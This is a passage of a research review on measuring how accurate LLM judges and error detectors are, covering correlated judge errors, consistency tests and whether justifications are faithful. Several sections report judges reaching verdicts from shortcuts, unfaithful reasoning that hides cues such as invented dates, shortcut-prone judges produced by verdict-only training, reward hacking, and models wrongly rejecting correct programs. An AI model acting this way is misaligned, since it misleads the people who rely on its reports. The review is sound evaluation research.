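Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, ran the same detector on both kinds of error. They studied a system that turns a question into a database query and writes an answer from the result. The system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds low-scoring answers. They planted 480 errors, 60 each of eight types, in answers labelled correct. When an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new result, so that the text contained no sign of the error. They also scored the unchanged answers as controls.

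| Errors tested | Faulty answers withheld | Sound answers withheld | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, four kinds covered by fixed rules | 100% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Planted, four kinds covered by a judge | 78% | 37% | 0.41 |
| The model's own, on the BIRD benchmark | 43.7% | 35.7% | 0.08 |
| The model's own, on the Spider benchmark | 54.8% | 49.0% | 0.06 |

The system withheld 70% to 90% of the errors covered by the judge, depending on the kind of error. But it also withheld 33% to 42% of the unchanged controls, so many of the altered answers would have been withheld anyway. On the model's own mistakes, the score was barely better than it would be if answers were withheld at random.

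The planted errors included tables that didn't exist and joins between unrelated columns, and the fixed rules caught every one. The model rarely made such mistakes. When it failed, it typically wrote a valid query that answered a slightly different question. The exact figures for the model's own mistakes are uncertain because another language model labelled the answers, and a rebuilt version of that labeller labelled about 9% of them differently. The score separated right from wrong answers about equally badly with either set of labels.

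Planted and natural errors can give closer results when the planted ones imitate real ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), trained a language model on labelled errors from 12 real data tables and had it generate new errors of the same kinds. They ran three conventional error-detection programs on generated and real errors in four tables. In every table, the programs ranked in the same order by F1 on both kinds of error, but their scores were so far apart that this was not a hard test.

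The sensitivities matched less well. Raha, the best of the three programs, caught 94% of the generated errors and 73% of the real ones in a table of companies, and 49% of the generated errors and 31% of the real ones in a marketing table. In tables of films and flights, it did slightly better on the real errors than on the generated ones. Liu and colleagues describe the results as closely aligned, but a gap of 21 points is too large for estimating sensitivity. The approach also needs a stock of labelled real errors to imitate, which teams with few labels lack.

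### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another label-free approach is to run several detectors on the same responses and estimate each one's accuracy from their agreement. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every response is either faulty or sound, that each detector has its own sensitivity and specificity, and that the detectors err independently given whether the response is faulty. If one detector misses an error, for example, the others are assumed to be no more likely to miss it than any other error.

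If that holds, two detectors flag the same responses more often than chance only because some responses really are faulty. Two independent detectors like the one in the 1,000-response example, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, each flag 16% of responses. By chance they would both flag 2.6%, but they actually both flag 5.8%. The excess equals *e*(1 − *e*) × J₁ × J₂, where *e* is the error rate and J₁ and J₂ are the detectors' values of J. Three detectors give three such excesses, one for each pair. Together with the share of responses that all three flag, these determine the error rate and the accuracy of each detector. Swapping "faulty" and "sound" throughout would fit the data equally well, so the method also has to assume that the detectors are better than chance.

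In practice a program finds the values by repetition:

1. It takes the majority verdict on each response as a provisional label.
2. It uses these labels to calculate the error rate and each detector's sensitivity and specificity.
3. It uses those figures to calculate the probability that each response is faulty, given which detectors flagged it.
4. It repeats step 2 with these probabilities in place of the labels, then step 3, until the figures stop changing.

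Step 3 uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a response is faulty, given the detectors' verdicts. This is *eA* / (*eA* + (1 − *e*)*B*), where *e* is the error rate, *A* is the probability that a faulty response would get this set of verdicts, and *B* is the probability that a sound one would. For three detectors like the example, at an error rate of 10%, the probability is 97% if all three flag the response, 64% if two do, and 8% if only one does.

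Jain and colleagues used only the number of responses that each of their 14 judges flagged. This method also uses which responses the detectors agree on, but it treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the three detectors are copies of one program and flag the same 160 responses out of 1,000. The method would estimate that the error rate is 16% and that all three detectors are perfect, even if they had missed 30 errors and raised 90 false alarms.

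### How much do language models err together?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges' mistakes are from independent. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' mistakes, averaged over every pairing of judges, was 0.391.

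The earlier correction for several responses to the same problem also applies to judges. It gives the panel's *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, about 2.6.

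All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The judges disagreed about which wrong answer to give on 22 of the 51, and gave the same wrong answer on the other 29. They were unanimous on 319 pairs in all, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and roughly 94% for a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main set, slightly worse than the majority vote, and did slightly better than the majority vote on one of the other sets.

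Choosing judges from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within a company to 0.39 between companies. Each of the three most similar pairs had judges from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. When all nine models side with a large minority of readers, they are not plainly wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

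Litvak's planted errors show the same pattern in a task closer to error detection. If the 11 systems on his leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven errors out of 100. Pooling their comments still raised the number caught well above the best single system's. A pool that flags whatever any system flags keeps the errors that only one system caught, whereas a majority vote discards them. The pool also includes every system's false alarms, which nobody has counted.

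### What agreement can establish without independence

Kohli could calculate the correlation only because people had labelled every item. Without labels, the verdicts look the same whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every error rate from 0 to 100%. Each pattern of verdicts, such as "the first two judges flag and the third passes", could be equally common among faulty and sound responses. The verdicts would then carry no information about which responses are faulty, and any error rate would produce the same data. Adding judges or repeating the question doesn't exclude this possibility. The mild assumption that judges flag faulty responses at least as often as sound ones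 doesn't exclude it either, because it allows the two rates to be equal. The precise answer from Dawid and Skene's method therefore comes from its independence assumption.

What does narrow the range is outside evidence about accuracy, such as the limits on a judge's error rates in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Lower limits alone are enough. If a detector's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, and it flags a share *f* of responses, the error rate lies between

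(*f* + *b* − 1) / *b* and *f* / *a*,

with results outside 0 to 100% cut off at those limits. For the example detector, lower limits of 60% and 88% allow any error rate from 4.5% to 26.7%, a wider range than with upper limits as well. The lower figure applies if the detector catches every error and has as many false alarms as the limit allows, and the upper figure if it has no false alarms and misses as many errors as the limit allows.

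A second detector can narrow the range without any assumption about how the two are related. If it flags 12% of the same set of responses and has a sensitivity of at least 80%, the error rate can't exceed 15%. This works only if the analyst records which detector gave which verdict. When the three economists applied the method to toxic comments with three models, using each model's verdicts separately made the range about half as wide as using only the number of votes.

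Using planted errors to set limits on a detector's sensitivity is risky. Venkat and Anjali's planted errors would have suggested a sensitivity of at least 70% for every kind of error tested, but the system caught 44% of the model's own mistakes.

### Asking one judge many times

A team with only one judge might run it ten times on each response and treat the runs as ten detectors. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven open models judged 250 responses to reasoning questions ten times each under three different prompts. They decided whether each response was right, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers could check the results against human labels.

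The runs were far from independent. In the set of 150 responses where about half were right, the correlation between runs on the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten runs were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent runs, according to the formula for effective votes with runs in place of judges.

A simple Dawid-Skene-style model, which treats the runs as independent, failed in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong responses that a judge accepts (1 minus sensitivity) never contained the value from the human labels. The judges mostly gave the same verdict in all ten runs, and this agreement raised the model's estimates of their accuracy.

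Zhang and Martinez propose a *beta-binomial* model instead. It gives each response its own probability of being flagged, drawn from a distribution. The mean of that distribution is the judge's sensitivity if the response is faulty, or its false-alarm rate if the response is sound. One extra parameter measures how strongly runs on the same response are correlated. At 0 the model is the same as the simple one, and at 1 every run repeats the first run's result, so further runs add no information. Estimating this parameter generally takes at least five runs per response.

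On the balanced data, the new intervals contained the correct value in 19 of 21 cases, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide, too wide to be very informative. On 100 harder responses, they contained it in only 12 of 21 cases. Most of the failures came from judges with a J of zero or less, which break the assumption that the judge is better than chance. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, a simpler way of fitting the model still underestimated the sum of the two error rates by about 10 points when the true sum was 25. Six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 under the benchmark's standard prompt.

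A few labels improved the estimates much more than extra runs did. For judges with a J of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the responses (five to seven of them) cut the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 29 points to 3. Random labels would help less, because the researchers used the true answers to choose a balanced set. The labels did not help them tell which individual responses were faulty.

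### Testing a detector for contradictions

Contradictions can prove that a detector is wrong without showing which verdict is right. If a judge flags a response in three runs out of ten and passes it in the other seven, at least three of those verdicts are wrong. If it prefers answer A to answer B, but B to A when their order is swapped, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge can also violate *transitivity* by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another such test is to check whether a verdict fits the judge's own justification.

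In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the order and transitivity tests to 13 judge models. They used 650 questions with six answers each, and every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. When the answers came from six models of varying ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7.2% of pairs. When one model wrote all six answers, making them closer in quality, the rate was 25.0%. GPT-5-Chat's rates were 14.3% and 43.6%.

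These figures give a minimum error rate. When the judge contradicts itself on a pair, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, so at least 12.5% of Gemini's verdicts on the closer answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Gemini's average was 4.08, which raises the minimum to 13.6%. Contradictions between the two orders already accounted for 3.75 of those changes, so also testing transitivity added little.

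Across the 13 models, judges with more contradictions also made more mistakes on questions with known answers. The rank correlation was 0.89 on RewardBench 2 and 0.80 on a set of deliberately misleading answers. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and across a range that wide, more capable models tend to do better on almost any test. The results support using contradictions to screen out poor judges, but not to estimate a given judge's accuracy from its score.

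Passing consistency tests proves very little about a detector's accuracy. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself, and neither would an error detector that never flagged anything. Of the seven models Zhang and Martinez tested, the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, had the most repeatable verdicts under the standard prompt, with a correlation of 0.885 between runs, but it caught only 21% of the wrong responses and its J was 0.09. Choosing a prompt because it reduces contradictions is risky for the same reason. Feng and colleagues reduced order contradictions by 16% by having judges first write down their criteria for each question, but a judge can apply a bad criterion consistently.

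Consistency is more useful for finding doubtful cases than for certifying a detector, and it can be tested in the model that answers as well as in the judge. Venkat and Anjali had their database system answer each question five times. Withholding an answer when fewer than three of the five results matched it (including the answer itself) stopped 32.9% of wrong answers on BIRD and 6.3% of correct ones. That is a J of 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the elaborate confidence score. The other two thirds of the wrong answers matched a majority of the results. In an illustrative case, a query counts the sites in one state by reading a location column that the organisation stopped filling in years ago, and returns 2 instead of 213. A model that doesn't know the column is out of date can make the same mistake every time.

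Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combined several of these signals into a risk score, calculated without labels, for each verdict of a panel of judges. The score rises when the panel is divided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and when swapping the order or changing the instructions changes the verdicts. They then used labelled benchmarks to test whether the panel's low-risk verdicts were more often right. On general-knowledge questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of all items and 6% of the lower-risk half. On human preferences between chatbots, the figures were 34% and 20%, and on the smallest benchmark 21% and 16%. A team could use such a score to choose which verdicts to label, as long as it also labels some of the low-risk ones.

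## Why can a correct verdict rest on faulty reasoning?

A verdict has only two possible values, so a detector that misreads a response can still be right about whether it contains an error. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector finds the real fault in 40% of faulty responses and flags 30% of the rest because of a fault that isn't there. Out of 100 faulty responses, it flags 40 for the right reason and 18 (30% of the remaining 60) for a wrong one. Its sensitivity is 58%, but 18 of its 58 correct flags (31%) were made for the wrong reason.

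If the detector imagines faults in sound responses equally often, its specificity is 70%. Under that assumption, the verdicts alone give the share of faulty responses in which it finds the real fault:

J / specificity.

Here that share is 0.28 / 0.70, or 40%. The detector in the 1,000-response example, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, would find the real fault in 67% of faulty responses. Only about 5% of its correct flags would be lucky, because its false alarms are rare.

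Real detectors give wrong reasons more often than this formula predicts. For GPT-5.5 on the proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, it predicts that about 10% of the correct flags were lucky, but 25% lacked an acceptable reason. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a wider gap. They collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 hard physics questions, and labelled the first false step in each solution. Eight detectors that didn't see the correct answers flagged 62% of the faulty solutions on average, but named the right step in only 26%, compared with the 41% that the formula predicts.

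Some of the misplaced flags may point to real errors, because more of them fell after the first false step than before it, and later steps can inherit a mistake. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists and a pair of debating models labelled the solutions separately, and when both named a false step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 solutions where both agreed with the final label, the detectors named the right step 38% of the time.

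### Lucky verdicts and lucky answers

A final answer to an open question is much harder to guess than a verdict. Of the 154 physics solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but most of these steps were harmless. Eight were in reasoning that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the answer.

Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One question was about which way a mute on a violin's bridge shifts a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the answer is correct because the mute's added mass happens to lower the frequency too. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions, so these counts are approximate.

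*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions with two-way choices. On mathematical problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. But when models had to choose the better of two responses, they often gave flawed critiques even when they chose correctly. This happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small judge-trained model's.

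In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly chose the first, but it cited the clear structure and said both responses were factually correct. The human reviewer had chosen the first because the second contained historical errors. The percentages count true but minor objections as flawed, and they rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each critique with a human one.

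### Cues that stand in for checking

A detector can beat chance without checking anything if faulty responses tend to look different from sound ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One response left out the name and exceeded the limit, and the models o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the other. The reasons o3 gave included the missing name and the excess length. Those from o3-mini included the winning response's emoji and its heading, which gave the length as under 100 characters. The heading was accurate, but o3-mini gave no sign of having counted.

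The final answer is a stronger cue. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their detectors the correct answers, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The detectors caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but no more of the 24 that had a right answer and a false step, where the estimated change was −8 points (interval −20 to +3). A program that only compared each final answer with the correct one would have scored 0.89.

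Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the detectors false reference answers, described as correct, and left the solutions unchanged. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions that the detectors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. Without a reference answer, detectors had named the exact false step in 177 cases. In 98 of those cases, the detector passed the solution when given the matching false answer. Anthropic's Fable 5, the most accurate detector without an answer, went from flagging 83% of the faulty solutions to 19%.

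False answers also made the detectors report nonexistent errors. When the supposed answer contradicted a solution labelled as having no false steps, the flag rate rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were for a step inside the argument instead of the final answer. This can also happen by accident in ordinary benchmarks, since 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer.

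Seeing other models' opinions can also lead a judge to reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer, another reviews it and a third judges. As the judge, gpt-oss worked through the problem itself when it had no agreement between the other two to rely on. When it saw opening statements from both, it tended to take shortcuts, such as repeating a claim as if that verified it, even when its verdict was correct.

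In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models can recognise right answers with wrong reasoning that they wrote themselves. In the "right for wrong reason" test, a model first answers a question correctly but gives a deliberately false explanation, without admitting that it is false. The same model then judges whether the text combines a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ten models averaged 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.24 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

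A low score could mean either that GPT-5 missed the false reasoning or that it wrote sound reasoning and then judged it correctly. A high score doesn't prove skill, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 1.00. In a separate comparison, the models that agreed with themselves more across the whole set of tests also repeated more doctor-confirmed medical mistakes.

### Training that rewards only the verdict

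Training can encourage shortcuts like these. Developers often train judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the human label. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a real finding, so training favours careful checking only if checking produces more correct verdicts than an easier cue.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained language-model judges in two ways from the same starting models. One method rewarded only correct verdicts, while the other also required reasons that matched those of human experts. During training, both groups of judges chose the right response almost equally often. But under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, whereas it fell to almost zero when training also rewarded matching reasons. Another language model classified the reasons, so the direction of each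 change is more certain than its exact size.

The judges that gave better reasons also did better on unfamiliar material. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge scored 79.1%, against 70.0% with verdict-only training, and the larger judge scored 82.0%, against 75.7%. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that didn't follow from them. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical system, instead penalises its verifier for reporting faults that don't exist.

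The paper calls a judge that is right for the wrong reasons "deceptively aligned". That term usually describes a model that hides its goals during training, but these experiments show only that the judge learned shortcuts.

### Coherence, faithfulness and correctness

A justification is *coherent* if it supports the verdict, *faithful* if it reflects what produced the verdict, and *correct* if its claims about the response are true. The solution to the water-tank problem, which wrongly gave 150 − 40 as 120, shows how these properties come apart:

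| How the detector reached its verdict | Its output | Coherent | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recalculated every step | "Error: 150 − 40 is 110" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It compared the final answer with an answer key | "Error: 150 − 40 is 110" | Yes | No | Yes |
| It miscalculated three eighths of 240 | "Error: three eighths of 240 is 80" | Yes | Yes | No |
| It passed the solution for its tidy layout | "No error: 150 − 40 is 110" | No | No | Yes |

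Researchers can test coherence with only the verdict and the justification, but they also need the response to test correctness. Faithfulness is harder to test because the first two rows have identical outputs. Researchers have to change something, such as the answer key, and see whether the verdict changes too.

Coherence is the easiest property to check, but it is poor evidence of correctness. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed people judges' justifications without the question or the two responses, and asked which response each justification favoured. The sample covered English, Norwegian and Urdu. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the justifications and the correct one from 2%. They couldn't tell for most of the rest. The justifications for wrong verdicts were therefore usually coherent.

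"Wrong" here means that the verdict differed from one annotator's preference, which a second person had reviewed, so some of these justifications may defend a reasonable difference of taste. Their coherence came from more than phrases such as "response A is better". When the researchers masked explicit statements of preference, an automated reader still recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 59% of the justifications and the annotator's preference from 23%.

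### Explanations in code review

A model's explanation sometimes contradicts its verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct and half with known bugs, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. Two of the three prompts also asked for an explanation. For the four models with published totals, GPT-4o classified about 2% to 5% of the explanations as contradicting the verdict.

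The direction of the contradiction between verdict and explanation depended on the model. GPT-4o had 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected a program that its explanation supported accepting. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147, and in 88% of them it accepted a program despite describing a defect in it. A reader who saw only the verdicts would miss those defects.

The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not have produced it. But asking for an explanation still changed the verdicts. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs in the HumanEval collection when it had to answer only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. It accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs with the first prompt and none with the other two. Its J fell from 0.71 to 0.42 and then to 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts changed in the same direction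 but much less, and the small model Mistral Small 3.1 wrongly rejected fewer programs when it had to explain.

Jin and Chen also checked the explanations for faulty programs that the models had correctly rejected. More than 90% described the right symptom, but between 38% and 75% named the right type of bug, depending on the model and collection. The first figure is unimpressive because "incorrect output" is the symptom of most bugs. The second may understate how good the explanations were. In the paper's example of a mismatch, a loop stops at 12 instead of 0. The model quoted the faulty condition and explained that the loop ends too early, which would have been enough for a programmer to fix the bug, but it called the bug "missing logic" when the label was "value misuse".

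### Testing whether a justification is faithful

Ideally, the information in the question shapes the written reasoning, which then determines the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut in which information passes directly from the question to the answer. The written reasoning can still look plausible and agree with the answer even though it didn't produce that answer.

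*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence for such shortcuts. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to questions, and models changed their answers without mentioning those features in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the answer depended on the reasoning. By 2025, models trained to reason at length still mentioned hints less than 20% of the time when they had used them. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to solve the task. A judge may therefore give a more faithful account of a long calculation than of a choice it could make without written reasoning, though these studies didn't test judges.

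In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on judges. They gave the two answers in each pair invented dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date than when it carried the older one. None of its justifications mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its justifications didn't mention the dates either.

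Mentioning the dates in a justification didn't remove their influence. The dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's justifications on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. On creative writing, they appeared in only 5% of justifications, and the shift was 29 points. Each test used only 100 pairs, and all six judges were older models, so the figures may not describe current ones.

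Comparing verdicts misses cases where a label changes only the justification. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) therefore also examines judgments in which the verdict stayed the same. Judges compared two summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. If swapping the labels changes the explanation but not the verdict, the explanation depends on something other than the summaries. The study found that labels and badges had substantial effects of this kind. The effects were smaller when the judge first had to write notes with quotations from the source. The judge could not edit these notes later and had to base its scores on them alone.

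### How explanations affect people who check

Unfaithful or incorrect justifications do more harm if they persuade readers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not the model was right, but didn't help them check its output.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping human fact-checkers judge claims that an AI model was unsure about. The kinds of help that were most useful when the model was right did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Showing only the evidence the model had found, alongside search results, worked better. This raised the checkers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it.

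The form of the explanation matters too. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, tested explanations that quoted relevant passages and described how they supported the model's verdict. People who read these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than people who read no explanation. The paper warns that selective quotation could still be highly persuasive.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

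None of these experiments had experts review errors flagged in long proofs or programs, where checking a claim takes more work. The experiments do suggest that a detector should name the step and quote the passage it flags, so that the reader has something to check. They also give a reason to collect reference labels before annotators see any justification.

### When a wrong reason matters

Some uses of a detector depend only on its verdicts. If a filter discards flagged responses and nobody reads its reasons, a false reason does no harm as long as the verdicts remain accurate. Similarly, correcting an error rate for the detector's mistakes requires only its sensitivity and specificity, however it reaches its verdicts.

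Training experiments give this view some support. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used judges to train other models, with the critique before the verdict, after it or left out. Putting the verdict first gave the best average performance in 12 of 16 settings. One possible explanation is that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can lead to a wrong verdict only when the critique comes first. Mikhailov and colleagues found that requiring a justification before the verdict did not reliably improve agreement with people. It helped slightly when judges assessed all criteria together and hurt slightly when they assessed each one separately.

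This argument fails when the material changes. Suppose a detector flags every long solution, and in the labelled sample 70% of faulty solutions and 10% of sound ones are long. Its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity 0.9, the same as for a detector that reads the steps. If a new model writes only long solutions, the length-based detector will flag everything and its J will fall from 0.6 to zero. A reader could not predict this drop from the old verdicts, but might from justifications that cite length as a fault or never identify a false step.

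Training a model on a judge's verdicts can cause such a change by itself. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a writing model with each of their two kinds of judge, it scored 69.1% on creative writing with the judge that had learned to give good reasons and 62.0% with the judge trained only on verdicts. On a set of hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping intervals.

Wrong reasons also matter when somebody has to repair the response, because fixing the wrong fault leaves the real one in place. They matter too when the purpose is to check the reasoning itself. Yeadon and colleagues liken a right answer that contains a false step to *reward hacking*, where a model gets an acceptable result by an improper method. A detector that mainly checks results will miss such cases.

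A justification specific enough to test can improve the verdict. When a model rejected a program, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix. They overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. On HumanEval, this reduced wrongful rejections from an average of 55% to 16%, though most models accepted slightly more faulty programs. However, the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct programs pass and faulty ones are meant to fail. Running those tests on the original program alone would have shown whether it was correct in most cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when no good tests exist.

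## How are a detector's justifications compared with human reasons?

The most direct check is *hand coding*, in which a person reads each justification alongside the response and decides whether it is sound. This must be repeated whenever the detector changes. Alternatively, experts can write down their reasons once, when they label the responses, and another model can match each new detector's justifications to those reasons. This takes less work, but it measures overlap with what the experts wrote, so it can miss correct justifications about faults that no expert mentioned.

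### Reading justifications by hand

Kamoi and colleagues asked their detectors for an explanation before each verdict. They then read the explanations that five detectors gave for 20 of GPT-4's responses in each of three tasks. They sorted them by whether the verdict was right and by what, if anything, was wrong with the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right for the right reason | (not used) |
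| Insufficient | Some requirements unchecked | Errors missed |
| Wrong | Right for a wrong reason | Wrong for a wrong reason |
| Absent | No reason given | No reason given |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations but made mistakes, especially on the mathematical word problems. The three open models often gave wrong reasons for right verdicts. They also reasoned wrongly about sound responses, which lowered their precision. However, twenty cases per task are enough to show only large differences. If 10 of 20 explanations are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of wrong explanations runs from 30% to 70%.

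The "insufficient" class matters most when the verdict is "no error". One real fault justifies flagging a response, but a detector is justified in passing a response only after checking everything that could be wrong with it. If a detector checks only two of four requirements and passes a sound response, its justification may contain nothing false but is still insufficient.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, used a similar scheme for models that mark faults at exact places in a text. In one task, six models read short reports generated from data, such as weather forecasts. They highlighted each faulty passage, assigned it to one of six categories and gave a reason. In another, they highlighted propaganda techniques in news articles. Seven of the researchers classified 216 of these annotations without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% of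 the annotations and 50.5% of the reasons fully correct. Models that reason at length before answering gave correct reasons 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the others.

The researchers then classified 108 annotations that paid annotators had made on the data reports. These annotators had passed a qualifying test that nearly four in five candidates failed. The table compares their annotations with the models' 108 annotations on the same task.

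| Classification | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

The human annotations were about as unreliable as the models'. The human annotators didn't have to give reasons, so the study compares only what the humans and models marked. The sample of model annotations had equal numbers from each category, which gives rare categories more weight than they have in ordinary use. Only one researcher classified each annotation, although the group discussed unclear cases.

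Some of the models' wrong reasons covered only one of several faults in a passage. Others objected to facts "missing" from the text or treated an opinion, such as a phone's "long-lasting usage", as a factual error. One stated incorrectly that the data contained no wind speeds. GPT-4o sometimes flagged a passage and then gave a reason why the passage was right.

Collecting reasons did not noticeably change how well the models located faults. In a test on 84 reports, Llama 3.3 had an F1 of 0.20 with reasons and 0.22 without, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.25 with reasons and 0.24 without. This may not hold for other tasks, since asking for explanations changed GPT-4o's verdicts a great deal in Jin and Chen's code reviews.

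### A coding sheet

These schemes suggest five questions that a coder can answer about any justification. The examples use the tank problem's solution, which wrongly gives 150 − 40 as 120.

| Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Is the quoted text in the response? | "Step 3 gives 150 − 40 as 130" |
| Is the claimed fault real? | "Three eighths of 240 is 80, not 90" |
| Does the fault matter? | "Step 2 leaves out the units" |
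| Does it support the verdict? | "No error: 150 − 40 is 110" |
| Did the detector miss a larger fault? | Any justification that doesn't mention the subtraction |

A program can answer the first question by searching the response for the quotation. To answer the next three, the coder has to read the flagged passage and enough context to understand it. The last question takes the longest because the coder has to read the whole response, which can take hours for a hard proof. If the experts listed the faults when they labelled the response, the coder can use their list instead.

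Each question also needs a "can't tell" option, because some justifications are too vague to check. Wang, Liu and colleagues tag these as "unfalsifiable", one of seven flaws on their list. The other six are comments only on style, claims of correctness without evidence, claims of relevance without evidence, praise for one response without a comparison, conclusions that don't follow, and contradictions. None of the seven tags covers whether a claimed fault is real, so a specific and relevant claim that is entirely false could go untagged.

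Coders shouldn't know which detector wrote a justification. For the first three questions, they ideally shouldn't know whether the verdict was right either, since knowing could make them more lenient. Two people should code some of the same justifications so that the team can measure their agreement. Coders should also be trained. Kamoi and colleagues spent about two weeks training their annotators, who each worked through five difficult practice cases per task and got detailed feedback. Anyone who made major mistakes got five more.

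### Rationale Consistency

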